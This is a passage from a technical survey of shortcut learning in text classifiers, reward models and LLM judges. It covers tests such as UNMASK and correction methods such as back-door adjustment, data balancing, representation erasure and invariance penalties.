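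5. For each accepted edit, UNMASK computes Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair), where p is the tested model's probability for the label that usually goes with the pattern. The model counts as exploiting the pattern if the average falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

The reliance screen can pass a word that the classifier never uses. Suppose a classifier for the film corpus recognises the site from other words, labels every fan review positive and ignores "Titanic". Of the 160 negative reviews with "Titanic", 80 come from fans, so it gets 50% of them wrong. Of the 340 negative reviews without the word, only 20 come from fans, so it gets 6% wrong. "Titanic" would pass the screen easily, but replacing it would not change any predictions. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, all ten patterns passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa.

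The paired test gave these results:

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Mean shift (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| shared words exceed 50% of the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
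| negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| a word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| "there" or "is" in the premise, "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "and" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | yes | no |
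| absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | no | no |

(Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never", but it evidently belongs to the whole list of 21 words.)

The results for each pattern were the same in all three training runs. The nine patterns confirmed for BERT amount to fewer than nine separate findings, because three measure word overlap and most of the others involve negation. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that each shift is an upper limit on what its pattern contributes, because GPT-4o tries to remove all the patterns in an example at once.

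They take the last row as proof that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee exploitation. That is right in general, but this row is poor evidence for it. The mean shift of −7.4 points is about the same as for patterns that passed, and the test had only 27 pairs. An effect of that size relative to its spread would need about 120 pairs for an 80% chance of passing. RoBERTa's results are better evidence. Its predictions barely moved on 78 pairs for "there" or "is" with "no" (t = −0.11), while BERT's shifted clearly on the same edits.

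### Can one remove "never" and keep the label?

UNMASK requires edits that preserve the label. In principle, paraphrasing can always change word overlap without changing the label. Negation is harder to edit because removing it tends to change the label. To keep a contradiction, the edited sentence has to express the negation in some other way.

Ravuru and Srivastava's own example shows this. The premise mentions pagoda-style temples in Nepal. In the original hypothesis, there are none because "no one" knows the style. In the edited version, temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The rule for negation returns false because "cannot" isn't among its 21 words, but the sentence is as negative as before. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid replacing a word with a synonym that the rule misses, but this edit passed anyway.

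Some sentences allow a cleaner edit, such as changing "He never stays awake" to "He always falls asleep". Where no such opposite is available, the editor must choose between a disguised negation and a weaker claim. A reviewer who checked 50 of the accepted NLI edits found that the label had drifted in five, for example because "never" had become "rarely". After such an edit, a good model should be less confident of a contradiction. If its probability of contradiction fell by 80 points in one edit out of ten and stayed the same in the others, the average shift would be −8 points, almost exactly the figure for negation.

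The five cases were borderline, so the real effect of such drift is probably smaller. Drift can't be the main explanation for the patterns that only BERT exploited, because both models received the same edits. For negation in general, though, "exploited" overstates the result, which shows only that the models are more confident of a contradiction when the negation takes a familiar form. This could reflect overreliance on "not" and "never", or just weaker understanding of rarer phrasings. Testing whether "not" alone produces the answer would still require keeping the word and changing its context.

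For sentiment, UNMASK found ten patterns in each of two corpora of film reviews, all of them lists of opinion words such as "excellent" or "terrible". Five patterns in one corpus and eight in the other had enough examples for the paired test, and none passed. The average shift was under one point. Each edit had to preserve the verdict, so GPT-4o replaced praise with other praise, which BERT recognized. The result shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words. Ravuru and Srivastava comment that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, which is implausible for a sentiment classifier and a word like "excellent". Names weren't among the patterns, so the result doesn't show whether BERT relies on them.

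### Retraining with the same rules

The rules can also automatically sort the training data into groups by pattern and label, which usually takes human annotators. Ravuru and Srivastava used these groups in several existing methods for making models less dependent on shortcuts.

For NLI, the best method trained a small model on the patterns alone and combined its predictions with the main model's during training, so the main model gained little by learning the patterns again. The method also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, and its accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of the original. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 74.5% to 78.6%. BERT still got only 19% and 35% right on two of the three kinds of non-entailment pair.

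CivilComments is a corpus of online comments with toxicity labels. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, here the lowest accuracy among 16 groups formed by two labels and eight identities that comments mention, such as "Muslim" or "black". Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups formed by automatic rules raised this accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 70.1% in 2023 with groups that people had labelled, so automatic rules seem to do as well here, although they never detected mentions of men or women.

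The evidence that the paired test helped is weaker. BERT scored 71.8% with the nine patterns that passed a stricter version of the test, in which GPT-4o removed one pattern at a time. It scored 70.7% with all ten, a difference smaller than the two or three points by which results varied between training runs. No method was best on both tasks. Retraining the last layer worked best for toxicity but did not help on HANS.

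Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first two steps on RewardBench2, a set of prompts with better and worse answers for evaluating reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model. In the part about safety, answers containing an apology were much more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 25.5). In another part, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected. But they didn't test a reward model, so these are correlations in the data. Many of the apologies presumably belong to refusals that were the right answer.

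### Do prompted language models avoid the problem?

In 2022, Joshi and colleagues hoped that large language models would offer a solution, because these models can do a task from a prompt with a few examples and needn't learn it from a biased corpus of labels. They have also already learned many constructions, and instructions or step-by-step reasoning can guide them further.

Later tests support part of this. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, loans and university admissions. Like UNMASK, its system has a language model propose features and write pairs of texts that differ in one of them. It then applies McNemar's test to the pairs whose two texts received different decisions.

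In the hiring task, changing names, pronouns or similar cues shifted the acceptance rate by about 3 to 5 points. Five models favoured women, and five favoured applicants whose names suggested they were Black. In the loan task, three models were more likely to approve applications written in more proficient English. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found shifts of 6 to 12 points on the same résumés, and Arcuschin and colleagues say the smaller effects fit with evidence that step-by-step reasoning reduces such biases. So reasoning may help, as Joshi and colleagues hoped, but the models' decisions still changed with these cues.

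Reading a model's explanation can't replace editing the input, because the explanation may not mention a feature that the model relies on. Arcuschin and colleagues reported only features that the models gave as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions that flipped, and they still found some in every model. Their test can't detect a feature that helps as many applicants as it harms. They also had to drop 42% of the proposed features because the edits changed something else as well.

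Effects are larger when language models judge other models' answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025. On creative writing, the difference ranged from 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 71 for Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the judges never mentioned the date in their explanations.

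Judges can arguably give some weight to the date on factual questions, since an old answer is more likely to be out of date and the judge may not be able to check it. That reason hardly applies to a short story. The figures are rough because each condition had 100 pairs, and these judges are now old models, but 71 points is far more than chance would be likely to produce.

A judge can also fail to respond to features it should use. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied a judge that decides whether a medical answer meets a written criterion. Like the word "not", the criterion is necessary for the verdict but means nothing without the answer. They kept the criterion fixed and had a language model write one answer that met it and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When they kept the answer fixed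 and reversed the criterion, the judge reversed its verdict in 16.8% or 32.2% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer.

The judge seems to often decide without combining the two texts, and a classifier given only the criterion could predict its verdicts better than chance. But the judge is small, and another small model wrote the contrasting answers, some of which may not have met or violated the criterion as intended. As with HANS, a failure can come from the new context.

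Models may also rely on word overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models mostly did better on inference pairs with metaphors in their original form than on paraphrased versions with less overlap. It measured overlap by edit distance, which also grows with sentence length, and scores were also lower on longer sentences. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether the models relied on shared words or the paraphrases were just harder.

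### Reward models

For a reward model R, the natural quantity to test is the margin between the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻ to a prompt x. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer to neutralise its formatting, length or tone while keeping its content, and compares

m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

before and after. The size of the change measures how sensitive the model is to the surface of the answer, and a negative margin afterwards means that the preference has flipped. If no valid rewrite is available, the method sets the sensitivity to zero. That is convenient for training, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the model is robust.

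Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of the field at the time. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers lowered the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. Unlike "Titanic", this phrase is relevant. Fein and colleagues argue that a good reward model should slightly prefer a correct answer without it, but prefer a wrong answer with it. All five models preferred the wrong answers without it too, so they rewarded confidence whether or not the answer was correct.

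They found a similar failure with users' opinions. They took questions where a reward model scored the correct answer highest and added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer to the prompt. The models then scored the wrong answer above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases.

Trying to remove a model's preference for an irrelevant feature, such as length, may leave the model relying on that feature in the opposite direction. Fein and colleagues had a language model pad correct solutions to mathematics problems from about 170 words to 480. An older reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for length, penalised the padded solutions and more often picked a shorter wrong one.

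These tests have the same weakness as UNMASK's edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) points out that rewriting an answer to change one relevant quality can accidentally change irrelevant ones that go with it. Using a short fixed phrase, like the one about not being sure, is safer because everyone can see exactly what changed.

Biases in reward models also affect the language models that people prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) compared answers to prompts that differed only in irrelevant demographic details. Standard reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but also increased the differences between them, partly because the reward model's scores depended on those details. Some of the failures appeared only in free-form answers, not in multiple-choice tests. As Joshi and colleagues hoped, a prompted model may never have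 seen the task's biased corpus, but it has learned from data on people's preferences, which contain correlations of their own.

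## Adjusting for a confounder, balancing the data and erasing a feature

When a test shows that a classifier relies on "Titanic", researchers can often correct this using the existing texts. If the corpus records the confounder, the classifier can average over it. Researchers can also change the mix of training examples until the word no longer predicts the label, or remove information about the word from the model's internal representation. These methods suit irrelevant words such as "Titanic" better than necessary ones such as "not".

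### Replacing P(z | x) with P(z)

An ordinary classifier in effect averages P(y | x, z) over the values of the confounder z with the weights P(z | x). "Titanic" changes these weights because it is evidence that the film is famous. In *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), Landeiro and Culotta therefore replace P(z | x) with P(z), the overall share of texts with each value of z:

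p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) × p(z)

This is Pearl's back-door adjustment. It gives the effect of setting x if z is not an effect of x and blocks every path between x and y that starts with an arrow into x. In the graph x ← z → y, z meets both conditions. Landeiro and Culotta do not interpret their predictions causally, since it would be strange to say that using a word causes someone to have a label. They want a classifier that still works when P(y | z) changes.

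In the earlier example, half of the reviews are of famous films. Of these, 80% are positive, compared with 40% of the reviews of other films. After adjusting for whether the film is famous, the probability of a positive review is 0.6 with or without the word "Titanic", the same as when we set the word ourselves.

Words that express a verdict keep their influence. Suppose "brilliant" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones, for famous and obscure films alike:

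| Words in the review | Unadjusted probability of a positive rating | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.479 | 0.517 |
| "Titanic" only | 0.683 | 0.517 |
| "brilliant" only | 0.847 | 0.834 |
| both | 0.928 | 0.834 |

The adjusted classifier loses some accuracy if nothing changes. It also depends on p(z), so the 0.6 is out of date if the share of famous films changes, but one can put the new share into the formula without retraining.

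### The implementation and why it needs a strong push

Landeiro and Culotta implement the method in three steps:

1. Append two features to each training text's list of words. They are (v, 0) if z = 0 and (0, v) if z = 1. Then fit a logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.
2. Count the share of training texts with each value of z.
3. For a new text, whose z is unknown, compute the prediction once for each value of z and average the results using those shares.

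*Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018), a later version, uses a linear model to explain why two extra features can change the weights of thousands of words. If y = β₀ + β₁x + β₂z, leaving out z adds β₂δ₁ to the coefficient of x, where δ₁ is the average difference in z associated with a one-unit difference in x. In the "Titanic" example, x is the word and z is the film's fame. With fame in the model, the word's coefficient β₁ is 0, and β₂ is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Famous films account for 90.9% of the reviews with the word and 44.9% of those without it, so δ₁ is 0.46. The product β₂δ₁ is 0.184, which is the whole gap between 0.764 and 0.580 in the original example.

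The penalty on squared weights works against this, because many words together can reveal z, and many small weights on them add up to a smaller penalty than one large weight on z. Raising v reduces the penalty on z. With v = 10, the weight on z can be a tenth as large as with v = 1 and have the same effect, so its penalty is a hundredth as large. The model then puts more of the association on z and less on the words.

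In their main test, Landeiro and Culotta used the tweets of 6,000 users to predict whether each lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They sampled the data so that the correlation between gender and city differed between training and test. Under the largest shifts, the version with v = 10 was about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression and 15 points more accurate than the version with v = 1, so most of the gain came from raising v from 1 to 10, not from the formula alone. When the correlation stayed the same, the method lost at most about 2 points of accuracy. Words such as "makeup" and "bestie" got weights near zero, while "dodgers" and "brooklyn" kept most of their weight.

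A sudden change in Canadian politics gave them a natural test. They predicted politicians' parties from their speeches, and the confounder was whether the politician was in government. In the 36th Parliament every Liberal was in government, and in the 39th the Conservatives governed. Data from the 36th alone contain no Liberals in opposition, so no adjustment can recover how Liberals speak in opposition. When they added data on five members of the 39th, discarding most of the old data and training on a balanced remainder worked best. With data on 58 members, the adjusted classifier did better.

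Gradual changes in confounding matter too. The 2018 version trained classifiers on US politicians' tweets from late 2013 and tested them on tweets from the next two and a half years. The confounder was whether a tweet concerned healthcare. Ordinary logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.785 where the correlation between topic and party had stayed the same and 0.64 where it had changed by 0.4. The adjusted classifier did about 8 points better where the correlation had changed. This result is more persuasive than those on resampled data because the shift occurred naturally.

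Adjustment can also be unnecessary. In Yelp reviews, adjusting for the reviewer's gender slightly lowered the F1 score. Men's and women's reviews were so similar that a classifier could barely distinguish them. δ₁ was therefore close to zero for nearly every word, and there was little bias to remove.

### When nobody recorded the confounder

Few corpora record the reviewer's gender or the fame of the film. One can train a second classifier to predict z, but its errors make the correlation between z and the label look weaker than it is, and the adjustment then removes too little. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, estimate the true correlation r from the observed one, r′:

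r = r′ × √(1 + Vₑ/V_z)

Here Vₑ is the variance of the second classifier's errors and V_z is the variance of z. If z has two equally common values and the classifier is wrong with probability e, the formula reduces to r = r′/(1 − 2e). In the film corpus from two sites, the correlation between site and label is 0.6. If a classifier got the site wrong for a random 20% of the reviews, the measured correlation would be 0.36.

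The method then flips predicted values of z, starting with the most confident predictions, until their correlation with the label matches the estimate. The paper says it starts with these because they are likely to be wrong, but that reason fits the least confident predictions, so the order is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

For the Twitter users, the gender classifier had an F1 score of 0.784, and the correction reduced the standard deviation of the city classifier's F1 score across different shifts from 0.064 to 0.021. This was nearly as good as the result with the recorded genders. But when the gender classifier's F1 score was only 0.557, the correction raised the standard deviation from 0.072 to 0.124. Gains were also smaller on a second task, recognising smokers, and adjustment lowered performance by about 5 points when there was no shift.

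The formula also assumes that the errors in z are unrelated to the label, which is risky when both predictions come from the same text. A classifier that predicts "fan site" for every positive film review and "critics" for every negative one is right about the site 80% of the time. But its predictions have a correlation of 1 with the label, so the formula returns a correlation of 1.67, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. The site classifier should therefore be trained on data in which site and label are independent.

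### Clinical notes from several institutions

Hospitals often pool their notes because each has too few. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) studies 4,405 passages about patients' social history, where the task is to detect mentions of drug abuse. Of the passages from the University of Washington, 41% were positive, compared with 20% of those from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. The gap probably comes from how the compilers chose the notes, but a classifier trained on the pooled passages still learns to treat the Washington style of writing as a sign of drug abuse.

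For training, they sampled 2,000 passages, with 50% positive from Washington and 20% positive from MIMIC, a ratio of 0.4 between MIMIC and Washington. They then varied this ratio in the test data. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier. They compared lists of the words present with embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a passage into 384 numbers:

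| Change in the test data | Single words | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Far more of the positives from MIMIC | adjusted better by 0.02–0.04 | adjusted better by 0.04–0.06 |
| More of the positives from Washington | unadjusted better by 0.01–0.02 | unadjusted better by 0.01–0.02 |

The result depends on direction because Washington already had the higher rate in training. Raising that rate further makes the source an even better clue, which benefits a classifier that uses it. Adjustment protects against a link that weakens or reverses, but an adjusted classifier can't also outperform an unadjusted one when the link grows stronger.

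With adjustment, the classifier using single words was more stable than the one using embeddings. This is plausibly because the single-word classifier gives an abbreviation common at one hospital its own weight, which can shrink to zero, whereas each number in an embedding mixes style with content.

Larger language models don't remove the problem. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) fitted a line to the AUPRC against the logarithm of the ratio, so a slope of zero means full robustness. When 20% of the passages were positive, the unadjusted slope was 0.012 for embeddings from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, close to the 0.016 for single words. Adjustment cut the slope for Sentence-BERT from 0.035 to 0.005, but it helped Llama 2 less.

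### Balancing the data

Balancing makes the label independent of another variable in the training data. Subsampling does this by discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. Reweighting keeps every example but gives more weight to those from small groups.

It matters a good deal which variable one balances. In the film corpus from two sites, one could balance the label against the word, keeping 160 reviews for each combination of "Titanic" and label. Or one could balance the label against the site, keeping 100 reviews for each combination of those two. The expected shares of positive reviews are:

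| Group | Original corpus | Label balanced against "Titanic" | Label balanced against site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans, with "Titanic" | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| Fans, without | 80% | 89% | 50% |
| Critics, with "Titanic" | 20% | 11% | 50% |
| Critics, without | 20% | 35% | 50% |

Balancing the data against the word "Titanic" makes it uninformative on its own, but the site still predicts the label, so other words that fans tend to use remain useful. Worse, within each site the title now predicts a negative review. The selection created this association, which the original corpus didn't have, and a classifier that recognises the site from other words will learn it. If the corpus records the confounder, one should balance against the confounder instead of the word.

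Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, compared balancing with 15 more elaborate methods and with ordinary training. They used three pairs of text sources and trained on data in which one source had four times the other's share of positives. They then reversed the ratio in the test data. The scores are worst-group accuracy, with one group for each combination of source and label:

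| Training | Drug abuse in notes | Death in hospital | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83% | 37% | 51% |
| Repeating examples from small groups | 87% | 47% | 58% |
| Discarding examples from large groups | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| LISA, the best of the other methods on average | 87% | 42% | 56% |

LISA mixes pairs of examples from different groups, so it also has a balancing element. Methods that penalise a model when its predictions or internal features depend on the source mostly did little better than ordinary training. The best result for deaths was 47% accuracy in the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The benchmark has only one confounder, which takes two values, and the published comparison leaves out back-door adjustment.

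Subsampling also becomes impractical with many sources. The rarest combination of source and label limits how much data remains, and some combinations may not exist, like the mediocre horror films in the earlier selection example.

### What balancing does for "not"

Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing works for a different reason when the word affects the label. Balancing can make "Titanic" independent of the label, as it would be without the confounder, but "not" usually wouldn't be independent of the label even then.

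In the corpus of 1,000 short reviews, with 630 "good", 70 "not good", 180 "bad" and 120 "not bad", balancing the data to make "not" independent of the label leaves 70 reviews with each phrase. A classifier that ignores "not" and judges by the adjective is right on 81% of the original corpus but only 50% of the balanced one, so balancing makes "not" more important to the classifier. Balancing helps because the rare phrase "not good" now counts as much as "good", which makes it harder for the classifier to do well without learning how "not" and the adjective combine. If the corpus has only three examples of a double negative, balancing won't teach the model much about them.

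Joshi and colleagues tested the difference on MNLI. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they put at the end of the hypothesis in 25% of the examples, and they arranged for 90% of these to be labeled "neutral". Their necessary feature was word overlap. They compared pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise with pairs in which fewer than 20% do. They subsampled each group so that the three labels were equally common, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other.

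Performance hardly differed between examples with and without "!!". But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, especially on entailment, even though overlap did not predict the label in the training data. Joshi and colleagues explain that the groups require different skills. For example, recognizing that "the whole week" means "the entire week" takes knowledge of synonyms, while recognizing that a man in northern Canada lives somewhere cold takes knowledge of the world.

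That explanation is convincing, but it weakens the comparison. The experimenters added the "!!" themselves, so the two groups contained the same kinds of sentences, but pairs with high and low overlap differ in many other ways. An irrelevant natural feature could produce a similar gap if it coincided with a difference in subject matter, as it might if a model were trained on reviews that mention *Titanic* and tested on reviews of documentaries. The experiment shows that balanced labels don't guarantee equal performance across groups, but it is weaker evidence that the necessity of overlap causes the gap.

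### Erasing a feature from the representation

Before it predicts a label, a language model turns the text into a vector h, which for RoBERTa-large has 1,024 numbers. Iterative null-space projection (INLP) tries to remove a feature from this vector:

1. Train a linear classifier, with weights w, to predict the feature from h.
2. Replace h with h − (w·h / w·w) w, which removes everything that this classifier used.
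3. Repeat with the new vectors until a linear classifier can no longer predict the feature.

Joshi and colleagues applied INLP to models trained on balanced data. Erasing "!!" had no significant effect on how well a linear classifier could predict the NLI label. Erasing word overlap took about 300 rounds, and by then accuracy had dropped sharply on high-overlap pairs without entailment, though less on average. When they erased negation, accuracy held up much better at first and then collapsed.

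They attribute the loss to combinations, arguing that if the model represents "not good" as a unit, removing "not" also removes the unit. But that doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose the vector contained one number for the presence of "not" and another for the sentiment of the whole review. In balanced data the two are uncorrelated, so projection would delete the first and leave the second. Erasing "not" is certain to do damage only if it happens before the model has combined the word with its context. The experiment therefore suggests that RoBERTa stores overlap and the information it needs for the label in much the same directions. Alternatively, 300 rounds, which can remove up to 300 of the 1,024 dimensions, may destroy too much information. Removing 300 random directions would help to distinguish these explanations.

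Erasing a feature can also remove information about the label when the two are correlated. In the film corpus, the verdict alone identifies the site of 80% of the reviews, so a classifier trained to find the site will use the verdict, and the projection will then remove the verdict. Tan and colleagues cite Kumar and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that this makes erasure counterproductive on real data. Joshi and colleagues avoided the problem by training the classifiers on balanced data.

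A newer method subtracts the confounder without trying to make it unreadable. In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep GPT-2's weights fixed and train 100 vectors that go in front of each text. They first train these vectors for the task. They then use a linear approximation of the network to find the change to the trained vectors that would make the model better at predicting the confounder, and apply that change in reverse.

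They compared this with a simpler version that skips the approximation and trains both sets of vectors from the same starting point. After the link between confounder and label reversed, the AUPRC on online comments was 0.79 instead of 0.53 if positives had been rarer in one group during training. If positives had been more common in that group, it was only 0.75 instead of 0.71. For drug abuse in clinical notes, the same method reached 0.92 in one direction and 0.65 in the other, and the 0.65 varied widely between runs. Such a correction therefore needs testing in both directions before anyone trusts it.

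### Why a necessary feature stays readable

One way to check a corrected model is to test whether the feature can still be read from its vectors. Mendelson and Belinkov found in 2021 that the feature was often easier to read after debiasing than before. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that has learned to treat "not good" differently from "good" must represent something from which "not" can be recovered.

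They measured readability by compression, which indicates how many times fewer bits one needs to transmit the feature's values to someone who has the model's vectors:

| Feature in NLI | Ordinary training | After subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Negation | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| "!!" | 47.6 | 10.2 |

Artificial sequences of symbols showed the same pattern. The symbol 2 stayed easy to read when it reversed the label, no matter how weakly it correlated with the label on its own, but when it had no effect on the label, it became harder to read as the correlation weakened.

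Only the change in readability is informative. After subsampling, "!!" was still much easier to read than overlap, and a linear classifier detected it 97.7% of the time. Some other debiasing methods barely reduced its compression. So readability doesn't prove that the model relies on a feature, and testing for that still requires editing the texts and comparing predictions.

### Matching the method to the graph

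| Method | When it fits | How misuse shows |
|---|---|---|
| Back-door adjustment | a recorded common cause of words and label, with every label at each of its values | words that express the verdict lose weight, or accuracy falls with no gain under shift |
| Balancing against the confounder | the same, or selection that left some examples of every combination | too few examples remain |
| Balancing against one word | an irrelevant word with no recorded confounder, or a necessary word with rare combinations | the word predicts the opposite label within a source, or accuracy still differs between groups |
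| Erasure | an irrelevant feature, after balancing | accuracy falls on texts where the word changes the label |

Adjusting for a variable that the text influences is wrong. For example, the number of "helpful" votes a review receives may depend on both its wording and its star rating. Comparing only reviews with the same number of votes would then create an association between words and ratings, as conditioning on a common effect of any two variables can.

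In unchecked NLI pairs, where the instruction to the crowdworker is the label, there is nothing to average over or balance.

Tan and colleagues recommend a stress test for any of these methods. It measures the classifier's performance on a series of test sets in which the link between source and label ranges from strong in one direction to strong in the other, and plots the results. A steep line means the classifier relies on the source. For ordinary training, worst-group accuracy was almost linear in the logarithm of the ratio, and accuracy on data like the training set was a poor predictor of accuracy after the link was reversed.

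A flat line doesn't by itself show that a classifier works, though, because random guessing also produces one. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments on predicting deaths from hospital records, a variant that used the linear approximation throughout had almost perfectly stable performance, with a slope of 0.01. But its average AUPRC was only 0.53, and random guessing would have scored about 0.50.

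## Training for invariance with penalties and several environments

Balancing and adjustment change how much each training text counts. Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss that grows when predictions depend on an unwanted variable Z, such as the film's genre. The goal is what Veitch and colleagues call counterfactual invariance, which means that changing Z should not change the prediction. Training can't enforce this directly, so it relies on consequences of invariance that can be observed in ordinary data.

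### What invariance implies in each graph

Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor f satisfies one of two independence conditions. Which one depends on the graph:

| Direction | Source of the association between Y and Z | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal (the label influences the text) | confounding or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Causal (the text influences the label) | confounding only | f(X) independent of Z |
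| Causal | selection only, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

The anti-causal condition follows from d-separation. An invariant predictor uses only the Z-free part of the text, so it is enough to show that this part is independent of Z given Y. In the anti-causal graph, the only arrow connected to the Z-free part comes from Y. Every path from Z to the Z-free part therefore ends with that arrow, so Y is either the middle of a chain or a common cause on the path. Conditioning on Y blocks the path in both cases, whether it runs through a confounder or through selection.

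In the causal graph, the arrow instead runs from the Z-free part into Y. If a confounder U links Z and Y, the path is Z-free part → Y ← U → Z. Y is now a common effect, so the path is blocked as long as we don't condition on Y. Selection opens the path because the corpus then conditions on something downstream of Y. Conditioning on Y closes it again, but also opens a path through the part of the text that Z influences and that affects the label, so the last row needs the association to be purely spurious.

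The two conditions usually conflict. Suppose that in every genre, "a waste of two hours" appears in 30% of negative reviews and no positive ones, and that 80% of horror reviews are negative but only 20% of comedy reviews are. A classifier that predicts "negative" whenever it sees the phrase is invariant to genre. But it predicts "negative" for 24% of horror reviews and 6% of comedy reviews, so its predictions are not independent of genre. Among negative reviews, it predicts "negative" for 30% in both genres.

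Research on fairness uses the same conditions when Z is a protected attribute such as sex. Demographic parity requires f(X) to be independent of Z, and equalised odds requires them to be independent given Y. Veitch and colleagues suggest that the graph could be used to choose between the two, but leave open whether that would be ethically sound.

### The penalties and the gap they leave

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a multiple λ of a penalty to the ordinary loss. For a Z with two values and a label with two values, the penalties are

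marginal = MMD(f(X) given Z = 0; f(X) given Z = 1)

conditional = Σ MMD(f(X) given Z = 0, Y = y; f(X) given Z = 1, Y = y), summed over the labels y.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. To calculate it, one finds the smooth function whose average differs most between the two distributions and takes the size of that difference. MMD detects differences even when the average predictions are the same, such as when predictions for horror films are all near 50% and those for comedies are near 0% or 100%. During training, the program estimates the MMD penalty from each batch of examples.

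A penalty of zero doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose half of all reviews mention the film's running time, regardless of genre and rating, and a classifier predicts "positive" for comedies that mention it and for horror films that don't. Within each rating, it predicts "positive" for half the comedies and half the horror films, so both penalties are zero, yet changing the genre would reverse every prediction. The ordinary loss rules out this useless classifier, but not a good classifier with a milder version of the same fault. A penalty also covers only the values of Z in the training data, so a classifier that treats comedies and horror films alike may still treat documentaries differently.

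### When invariance helps after a shift

Veitch and colleagues consider shifts that change only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule, while the causal graph and the overall share of each label stay the same. They prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors after the shift.

The anti-causal case needs no further assumption. By Bayes' rule, the best prediction from the Z-free part depends only on P(Z-free part | Y) and P(Y). The graph implies that P(Z-free part | Y) stays constant, and P(Y) stays constant by the definition of the shift.

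In the causal case with selection, the association has to be purely spurious. With confounding, the effects of the text and the confounder must also be additive:

Y = g(Z-free part) + h(U) + noise.

To see why, suppose that shoppers find detail helpful in reviews of shoes but not in reviews of novels, where it gives away the plot. Detailed shoe reviews are helpful 80% of the time and brief ones 20%, and for novels the figures are reversed. Half of the reviews of each product are detailed. If 90% of the reviews are about shoes, 74% of detailed reviews are helpful. If 90% are about novels, only 26% are. Half of all reviews are helpful in both cases, so moving from the first to the second counts as a permitted shift, but a predictor that had learned to label detailed reviews helpful and brief ones unhelpful would be wrong about most reviews after it. If detail raised the chance of being helpful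 by the same amount for both products, it would still be useful for prediction after the shift.

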